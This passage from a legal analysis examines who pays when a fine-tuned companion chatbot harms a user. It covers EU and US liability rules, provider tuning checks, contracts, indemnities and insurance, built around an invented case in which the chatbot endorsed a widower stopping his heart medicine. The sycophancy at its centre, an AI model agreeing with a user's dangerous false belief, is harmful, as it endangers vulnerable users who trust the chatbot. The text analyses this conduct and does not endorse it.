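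- **The fault lies in a part the modifier didn't touch.** This suits a company that repaints a car with bad brakes. It suits a language model badly, because tuning can affect behavior that the training examples never mention. A replay test is the best way to show which model had the fault.

A company also escapes if the defect resulted from compliance with legal requirements, but no law required this chatbot to agree with him.

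### Evidence and presumptions

European claimants often have weaker rights to a company's documents than Americans do, but Article 9 narrows the difference. Once the widower has presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. He could ask for the tuned weights, the system prompt and the studio's test results. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees the training file. Because he can use the article only against a company he is suing, he may have a reason to sue the provider even if his claim against it is weak. A defendant can also ask him for disclosure if it shows that it needs evidence to counter his claim.

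A court presumes that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage (Article 10). The safety-rule presumption is less helpful to claimants because the AI Act's accuracy requirement does not cover companion chatbots.

The presumption about causation could help him even more. When a claimant has established a defect and the harm is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm. A tendency to endorse stopping necessary medicine typically leads to untreated illness, so once he had established the defect, the defendants would have to show that he would have stopped anyway or that his heart would have failed regardless. In the invented American case, he had to prove each step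 of causation himself, and the chance that all of them held was only 46%.

A court must also presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. A replay test would often be good evidence that they are likely. But if an expert can easily run one, it is harder to argue that the difficulties are excessive. A defendant can rebut any of these presumptions with good evidence of its own.

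### Paying and recovering the money

When several companies are liable, the injured person can collect the whole loss from any of them (Article 12), and the company that pays can seek reimbursement from the others under national law (Article 14). No contract can reduce the injured person's rights (Article 15). Their compensation can be reduced if their own carelessness contributed to the harm, but not because another party also contributed (Article 13).

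The operator can't recover its payment from the studio if the studio was a micro or small enterprise when it released its model and the operator had agreed by contract not to seek recovery. The user can still sue the studio directly.

An injured person normally has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the responsible company. They must also sue within 10 years of the product's release, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the 10-year limit for the modified product.

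### What national law still covers

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have made evidence about high-risk systems easier to obtain and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal. Hacker and Holweg call the withdrawal possibly hasty and ill-conceived, and say it leaves a significant gap.

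The gap mainly affects people whose harm falls outside Article 6 of the Directive, such as victims of defamation or discrimination and users who lose only money. It also affects claims against companies that don't count as manufacturers. These claimants depend on national law and generally have to prove fault and causation without the Directive's presumptions. In Germany, for example, section 823 of the Civil Code protects health, property and certain other rights, and also allows claims for breach of a statute meant to protect individuals. Hacker and Holweg believe that the AI Act is such a statute. Even if they are right, a claimant would have to prove a breach, and few of the Act's duties apply to an ordinary companion app.

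National courts can still develop a duty of care. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions if it failed to act after learning about them. Hacker and Holweg would apply the same principle to language models and to the companies that fine-tune them. Under that principle, an operator that received complaints about its chatbot's medical advice could be liable if it failed to act on them.

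### The heart tablets case in Germany

Suppose all three companies first put their products on the German market in January 2027, and the widower is harmed there that spring. His best claim would be against the operator. He wouldn't have to prove carelessness, and the operator couldn't reduce what it owed him by blaming the studio. The studio would probably also be liable, because the tuned model was already dangerous before the operator added its prompt. Proof that the studio had tested carefully wouldn't be a defence in itself, though it might be enough to win an American negligence case.

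The provider's liability depends on how the studio tuned the model. If the studio had used open weights, the provider would have a strong defence, because the original model rarely agreed with the widower. With hosted tuning, the provider carried out the modification and could be liable for the tuned model. Under American law, the provider would more often escape liability as the supplier of a sound component. It would also escape liability under the attribution rule that Hacker and Holweg propose, since the untuned model nearly always corrected the widower, but that rule doesn't easily fit the Directive's wording on control.

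He might still receive less money than in the United States, because the Directive provides compensation and not punishment, and awards for pain and suffering tend to be lower in Germany. His health insurer would probably have paid most of the medical bills already, and the right to recover those costs could then pass to the insurer (Article 5).

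## Fine-tuning policies, contracts and the division of the loss

A court can order any of the three companies to pay the injured user, but the contracts between them often determine which one bears the cost in the end. Providers' standard terms tend to pass that cost to the customer. The customer may have no money and no insurance that covers the claim, so the user's compensation can depend on which companies are still in business.

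### What the tuning services check

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. Since 2 July 2026, customers who haven't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days can't start new jobs, and the rest lose access on 6 January 2027. On 14 January OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and every tuned version of them, so a studio that tunes GPT-4.1 in the first days of January will have about a week to use the result. OpenAI announced this shutdown only three months ahead, although its stated minimum notice for a generally available model is six months.

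After 14 January, an expert could run a replay test on a model based on GPT-4o only if OpenAI agreed to provide dedicated capacity, which it offers in some cases. OpenAI also scheduled its evaluation tool to close on 30 November 2026, so a studio that kept its test results there needed to copy them before then.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon have offered hosted tuning too. In documentation from March 2025, Microsoft described automatic checks before and after training. It screened the customer's training file for harms such as hate, self-harm and violence, and stopped the job if the content exceeded a severity limit. It then tested the tuned model for harmful responses before the customer could deploy it.

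OpenAI screens files as well. In a post on its forum, *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer complains that OpenAI rejected a training file as unsafe without explanation, although the customer considered it clean. After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, which include violence, hate, self-harm, sexual content, illicit acts and advice that breaks its policies. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model. The categories don't include factual accuracy or sycophancy. OpenAI tells customers to test for themselves whether the model suits their purpose.

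Google's and Amazon's services also report a tuned model's loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the customer's examples. A studio that tuned a model on warm answers could therefore see a low loss even if the model had started to agree with users' false beliefs.

### Rules on companion and medical use

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, allow companion apps. The table compares them with the other providers' rules and with two licences for open weights. These are Meta's Llama 3.1 licence and Apache 2.0, a general open-source licence that covers Qwen-32b, one of the models in the *Nature* study.

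| Terms | Rules most relevant to a companion chatbot |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | No tailored advice that requires a licence without a suitable professional's involvement; no exploiting people's vulnerabilities |
| Microsoft, 2025 | No erotic or romantic chatbots |
| Google's Gemini API, 2025 | No medical advice; no apps aimed at under-18s or likely to attract them |
| Amazon, 2025 | Risk assessment, testing and human oversight when AI makes decisions that affect someone's health or safety |
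| Llama 3.1 | No unlicensed practice of medicine; users must be told about known dangers |
| Apache 2.0 | No limits on use; anyone who distributes changed files must mark them as changed |

Microsoft's rule comes closest to banning companion chatbots, but it would still allow one that offers only friendship. The rules on health are easier to break by accident. The widower in the heart tablets case brought up his medicine himself, and a chatbot that told him he could stop taking it was arguably giving tailored medical advice. The answer that hurt him could therefore also have put the operator in breach of the provider's rules.

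Only Meta's rule on known dangers, among those in the table, would clearly require a warning about a sycophantic model. A studio that had never tested its model could still say it knew of no danger, though that excuse is less convincing now that *Nature* has published the evidence. Users also generally can't enforce a licence between Meta and the studio.

A studio could overlook two of OpenAI's new rules. The first requires approval for services that give other companies direct access to OpenAI's models, which may include a studio that licenses a hosted model to several apps. The second forbids customers to use OpenAI's models to prepare training data for a substitute for OpenAI's products. As OpenAI's tuning service closes, a studio might use an OpenAI model to write warm training answers, as the *Nature* researchers did, and then tune an open model on them. If the resulting chatbot counts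 as a substitute, the studio would need OpenAI's permission.

### A fault the safety checks would probably miss

Ibrahim and colleagues made their warm version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and tested it there, so OpenAI's checks at the time evidently didn't block it. The study's warm models still refused harmful requests, so they would have passed a check that counted refusals. In early 2026, customers received error messages that named one of OpenAI's checks "refusals_v3", which suggests that at least one check counts refusals.

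The category for advice that breaks OpenAI's policies is the most likely to catch the problem. But it would work only if the test included users who wanted to stop their medicine and sounded sure that this was safe. OpenAI's description of the category isn't detailed enough to tell whether it does. The self-harm checks would probably miss the problem, because the widower doesn't want to hurt himself and the chatbot's reply sounds kind.

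A provider that already tests each tuned model could also compare how the model responds to false beliefs before and after tuning. Automatically blocking models that do worse might be too strict for a customer who wants a gullible video game character, so a clear warning would be better in that case. A model for a companion app could be blocked until someone had reviewed it.

The studio might try to blame the provider for passing its model. American law sometimes holds a company liable for carelessly carrying out a safety check it had no duty to do, if someone relied on the check and was hurt. The studio would have trouble showing reasonable reliance, because OpenAI lists what it tests and tells customers to do their own testing. The widower would have even more trouble, since he had never heard of the check. The argument would be stronger if a salesperson had told the studio that models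 that passed were safe for vulnerable users.

### What researchers assume and what contracts provide

Technical papers on hosted fine-tuning often assume that the provider is responsible for safety. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) states that hosted fine-tuning "places complete responsibility for ensuring safety on the service provider". *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) places responsibility "squarely" on the provider, and *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) states that providers "bear direct responsibility" for the safety of tuned models' outputs.

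The assumption makes sense for engineers, because the provider runs the training and can change it. But these papers offer no legal analysis to support it, so a lawyer shouldn't cite them for it. They also concern a different danger, in which a customer's file includes malicious examples and the tuned model starts to help with requests it should refuse.

Their solutions would probably do little for a model tuned to be warm. Yi and colleagues compare the direction in which the customer's file moves the model's weights with the direction in which a small set of safety examples would move them. If the two conflict, their method removes the conflicting part of the customer's change. On a scale where −1 means exactly opposite directions, a wholly malicious file scored −0.16 and a harmless one scored 0.02, so the method had nothing to remove from the harmless file. A file of kind, accurate answers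 would probably score as harmless too.

Zhang and colleagues show that fine-tuning on harmless files can also weaken a model's refusals. After they tuned GPT-4.1 on examples of database queries, it complied with 12.4% of malicious requests, up from none. Brief extra training on ten safety examples brought the figure back to zero. This repair takes very little training, but it teaches the model to refuse, and the warm models in the *Nature* study had not lost that ability.

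Providers' contracts put the responsibility on the customer. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, the customer is "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for judging whether they are accurate and suitable. A court hearing the widower's claim would have to consider the engineers' account of who can prevent the harm, but it could largely ignore the contract's terms on who pays for it.

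### Disclaimers, caps and indemnities

Three kinds of clause do most of the work, and OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has all of them:

- **A disclaimer** limits what the seller promises. OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation in all important respects, but makes no promise that the content will be accurate.
- **A liability cap** limits what one party can recover from the other. Here the limit is whatever the customer paid OpenAI in the previous 12 months. Neither side can normally recover indirect losses, such as lost profits.
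- **An indemnity** here requires the customer to cover outsiders' claims related to its applications or content, including OpenAI's legal fees. OpenAI covers the customer only against claims about intellectual property, such as copyright.

A newer version has applied since 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. ConductAtlas' summary, *OpenAI Business Terms*, describes the same kind of cap and the same promise about intellectual property.

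The cap in the 2025 agreement doesn't apply to indemnities, which puts a small studio at a disadvantage. Suppose the studio in the heart tablets case has signed similar terms with its provider and paid $6,000 in the past year. If the studio claims for losses it blames on the provider's poor instructions, it can normally recover no more than $6,000. But if the provider has to pay the widower $60,000 and spends $150,000 on lawyers, it can ask the studio for the full $210,000.

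The main exception to the cap is for deliberate misconduct and gross negligence, which means carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake. A provider that measured a serious side effect of warmth tuning and hid it from customers might lose the cap's protection.

Providers also exclude some modified models from their own indemnities. OpenAI's older *Business terms* excluded claims arising from fine-tuning by anyone other than OpenAI, and the 2025 agreement excludes claims arising from modification by others more generally. A customer of the hosted service could argue that neither exclusion applies, because OpenAI did the training. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the indemnity for outputs also doesn't apply if the customer had no right to use its fine-tuning file, or combined the output with another company's products. These indemnities all concern intellectual property. OpenAI's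 standard terms don't promise to protect a customer from an injured user's claim, whether or not anyone has modified the model.

Switching to open weights may not remove the customer's duty to indemnify the model's supplier. Under the Llama 3.1 licence, a studio must indemnify Meta against claims that arise from the studio's use or distribution of the model. Apache 2.0 requires this only if the studio offers its own customers a warranty or accepts extra liability, and then only for claims that result from that offer. Under both licences, the model comes with no promise that it works. A studio choosing between models with similar test scores should therefore compare the licences before the scores.

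A customer with enough bargaining power can get better terms. OpenAI removed the customer's indemnity from the version that the US government approved on 30 April 2026, and the liability cap in that version doesn't apply to injury or death caused by the supplier's negligence. Federal law also played a part, since it generally stops agencies from promising to pay unlimited future claims. The customer is still solely responsible for judging accuracy.

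### Why these clauses don't bind the user

A contract normally binds only the people who agree to it. The widower made no agreement with the studio or the provider, so he can ignore the cap in their contract. If the provider owes him $60,000 in tort, it must pay the full amount even though the studio paid only $6,000 for the service.

He did accept the operator's terms, which raise the problems with warnings and arbitration that affect any claim against a companion app. An operator can also write those terms to protect its suppliers. The studio might then try to use the operator's arbitration clause, though courts disagree about when a company can rely on an agreement it didn't sign.

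The contracts between the companies can still be evidence in the widower's case. The provider could point to the clause on accuracy to show that it reasonably expected the studio to test the model. His lawyer could reply that the provider sells to beginners and knew that many of them never run such a test. If the studio had promised the operator in writing to test whether the model agreed with dangerous beliefs, and then hadn't, that promise would be some of the best evidence against the studio.

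### Should contracts decide most AI liability?

In *How Should AI Liability Work?*, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that contracts are the best way for companies doing business together to divide foreseeable losses. He thinks lawsuits produce erratic results, with a few lucky people winning large sums. He also expects courts to extend liability to AI whether or not legislators act, so he doesn't think developers can rely on today's disclaimers.

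Ball imagines AI systems negotiating a separate contract for each business use. A florist would get generous protection from the AI company, while a hospital would face stricter terms because mistakes there could do more harm. The contracts could include payments to injured outsiders, and legislators could set minimum standards, as they do for insurance. In return for protection from tort claims, developers would have to publish basic information about how their models perform. Ball presents this as one idea among several and accepts that it wouldn't be enough for catastrophic risks.

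A reader's reply to the essay identifies the main gap, which is that the difficult cases involve a careless developer and an injured person who has no contract with it. Nobody has to sign a contract with an AI company, so it is unclear why an agreement between two businesses should take away an outsider's right to sue.

Ball's argument works well for the three companies in the heart tablets case. The studio and the operator could agree that the studio tests the model and the operator tests the finished app, and they could adjust the price to match. They know more about the costs of testing than a judge does. A negotiated contract would also be fairer than the current standard terms, under which a studio pays the same whether it makes a companion for the bereaved or a tool for sorting invoices.

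It works badly for the widower, who couldn't negotiate, didn't know that the model had become more sycophantic, and couldn't compare its risks with those of another app. Payments to outsiders would help him only if the contract set them high enough and the company that promised them could pay. Legislators could solve both problems by fixing minimum payments and requiring insurance, but they would then make most of the decisions that Ball wants to leave to the contract. A safer rule would let companies divide the cost among themselves and let the user keep the right to sue all of them.

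### Dividing the $400,000

If a jury finds all three companies liable, it usually assigns each a percentage of the fault, a method called comparative fault. If it assigns 50% to the operator, 35% to the studio and 15% to the provider, their shares of the $400,000 are $200,000, $140,000 and $60,000.

Those percentages assume that the widower has proved his case against the provider, which would be the hardest of the three to prove. Juries set such percentages by considering how careless each company was and what it knew, as well as how much it contributed to the harm. The operator could receive the largest share because it chose to offer the app to lonely people, wrote the gentle prompt and released the finished product without testing it.

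An expert could still help by estimating how much the tuning and the prompt each contributed. In the invented replay, the original model with a plain prompt agreed with the man in 2 of 100 runs, and the tuned model with the gentle prompt agreed in 41. That leaves 39 extra agreements to divide. The difficulty is that the prompt added only 1 agreement to the original model but 21 to the tuned one. A method named after the economist Lloyd Shapley averages the two:

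prompt = (1 + 21) ÷ 2 = 11

tuning = (18 + 38) ÷ 2 = 28

The tuning therefore accounts for 72% of the extra agreements and the prompt for 28%. Unlike the attributable fractions, these shares add up to 100%. The calculation leaves out everything the operator knew about its users, so the studio would object to the 50–35–15 split if the operator had used the same numbers to argue for a smaller share. A jury could reasonably give that knowledge more weight than the percentages.

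#### When one company can't pay

Under joint liability, the widower can collect the whole $400,000 from any company that is liable. If he collects it from the provider, the provider can claim $200,000 from the operator and $140,000 from the studio. This right to recover from the others is called contribution. Under several liability, each company owes him only its own share.

The difference matters most when a company is insolvent. Suppose the operator has closed down with no assets. Under several liability, the widower receives only $200,000. Under joint liability, he can still recover everything, and many courts divide the missing share among the remaining companies in proportion to their fault. The studio and the provider have shares of 35 and 15, so they take on 70% and 30% of the operator's $200,000:

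studio = $140,000 + $140,000 = $280,000

provider = $60,000 + $60,000 = $120,000

The rules vary between states. In Florida, each defendant in a negligence case generally pays only its own share. California keeps joint liability for financial losses but not for pain and suffering, so the widower could recover his medical bills and lost earnings in full from any liable defendant. In Texas, a defendant normally owes the whole amount only if it is more than 50% responsible, so this operator, at exactly 50%, would owe only its share.

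#### If the user was careless too

The jury might decide that the widower was 20% at fault for trusting a chatbot over his doctor. His damages would fall to $320,000, and the companies, under the same split, would pay $160,000, $112,000 and $48,000. Some states would deny him any money if his share of the fault reached about half.

If the operator can't pay, the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law, requires a careless claimant to bear part of the unpaid share. The man, the studio and the provider would split the operator's $160,000 in the ratio 20 to 28 to 12. The man would lose another $53,333 and receive $266,667. In total, the studio would pay $186,667 and the provider $80,000.

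#### Early settlements

Suppose the provider settles before trial for $30,000, and the jury later puts its share at $60,000. Some states subtract what the provider paid, which leaves the others owing $370,000. Other states subtract the provider's full share, which leaves $340,000, so the widower loses the $30,000 difference. His lawyer needs to know which rule applies before accepting an offer from the provider, the company most likely to have money.

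### How an indemnity changes the result

If the studio has agreed to indemnify the provider, the jury's percentages don't change, but the provider can pass its share of the loss to the studio. The figures in the table are based on joint liability unless otherwise noted, and exclude legal fees.

| Situation | Operator pays | Studio pays | Provider pays | Widower receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three can pay | $200,000 | $140,000 | $60,000 | $400,000 |
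| All can pay, with the indemnity | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Operator insolvent | $0 | $280,000 | $120,000 | $400,000 |
| Operator insolvent, with the indemnity | $0 | $400,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Operator and studio both insolvent | $0 | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Operator insolvent, several liability | $0 | $140,000 | $60,000 | $200,000 |

With the operator gone, the indemnity makes a studio with 35% of the fault responsible for the entire loss. If that bankrupts the studio, the cost goes back to the provider. A large provider that demands an unlimited indemnity from a three-person studio may get very little protection. The provider would do better to require the studio to run a proper test, because that could prevent the claim.

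The indemnity also might not cover the provider's own negligence. Courts in many states won't read one that way unless the wording is clear, and Texas requires the contract to say so expressly. OpenAI's 2025 clause covers claims related to the customer's applications but doesn't mention OpenAI's negligence. If a jury found a provider with similar terms 15% at fault for failing to warn its customers, the studio could argue that it never agreed to pay for that failure. The provider would reply that the clause would have little purpose if it excluded every claim in which the provider was at fault.

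The parties may also dispute whose application it was. The studio signed the provider's terms, but the operator built the app. A careful provider would define the customer's applications to include any product that uses the tuned model.

The studio can protect itself with an indemnity from the operator. If the operator promises to cover every claim from its users, and can pay, it bears the whole $400,000. An operator with any bargaining power should refuse to cover faults in the tuning, or at least ask for the studio's test results first. In a sensible compromise, the studio would cover errors that the tuned model makes with a plain prompt, and the operator would cover the additional errors that its own prompt causes. Both could then measure their risk before signing.

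A company that provides an indemnity will want to control the case. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the party that has to pay also chooses the lawyers and runs the defence, although it needs the other party's consent to a settlement that would make that party admit liability. A studio could end up directing a large provider's defence when the studio's best argument is that the provider was to blame. The studio would need separate lawyers and should raise the conflict at once.

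### Insurance and exclusions for AI

The widower may still be compensated if the operator goes bankrupt, because a standard liability policy requires the insurer to pay even then. But the policy has to cover the claim, and insurers have started to exclude claims involving AI.

General liability insurance normally covers bodily injury to a customer. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for injuries arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' policies, which applies to almost any use of AI. A business that uses a chatbot only to draft emails might accept such a clause, but a companion app's product is the chatbot, so the exclusion could remove most of the protection the company thought it had bought.

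Many technology companies also have errors and omissions insurance, which covers customers' losses from faulty software or bad service. This could include losses from a model's wrong answers, but the policy often excludes bodily injury because insurers assume the general policy will cover it. A studio with both policies could therefore be uninsured for the widower's claim if its general policy excludes injuries caused by AI.

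Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched one through Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. A company that has tuned a model for warmth should ask how the insurer will set the expected level of performance. If the insurer first assesses the model after the tuning, it may treat the higher error rate as normal, and the policy might not pay for the errors that the tuning caused.

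Before signing an indemnity, a studio should also check that its policy covers liabilities it takes on from other companies by contract. Standard general policies exclude many such promises but make an exception for some agreements to pay for another party's liability for injuries. The studio must also answer the insurer's questions truthfully. If it had found that its chatbot agreed with false medical beliefs dangerously often but told the insurer that it knew of no problems, the insurer might be able to cancel the policy when the widower's claim arrived.

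Operators often ask suppliers to add them as an additional insured on the suppliers' policies. That gives the operator a direct right to the fine-tuning studio's insurance, which can be worth more than an indemnity from a company with few assets. But it doesn't help if the policy excludes generative AI, so the operator should read the exclusions rather than rely on a one-page certificate that shows only the policy's limit.
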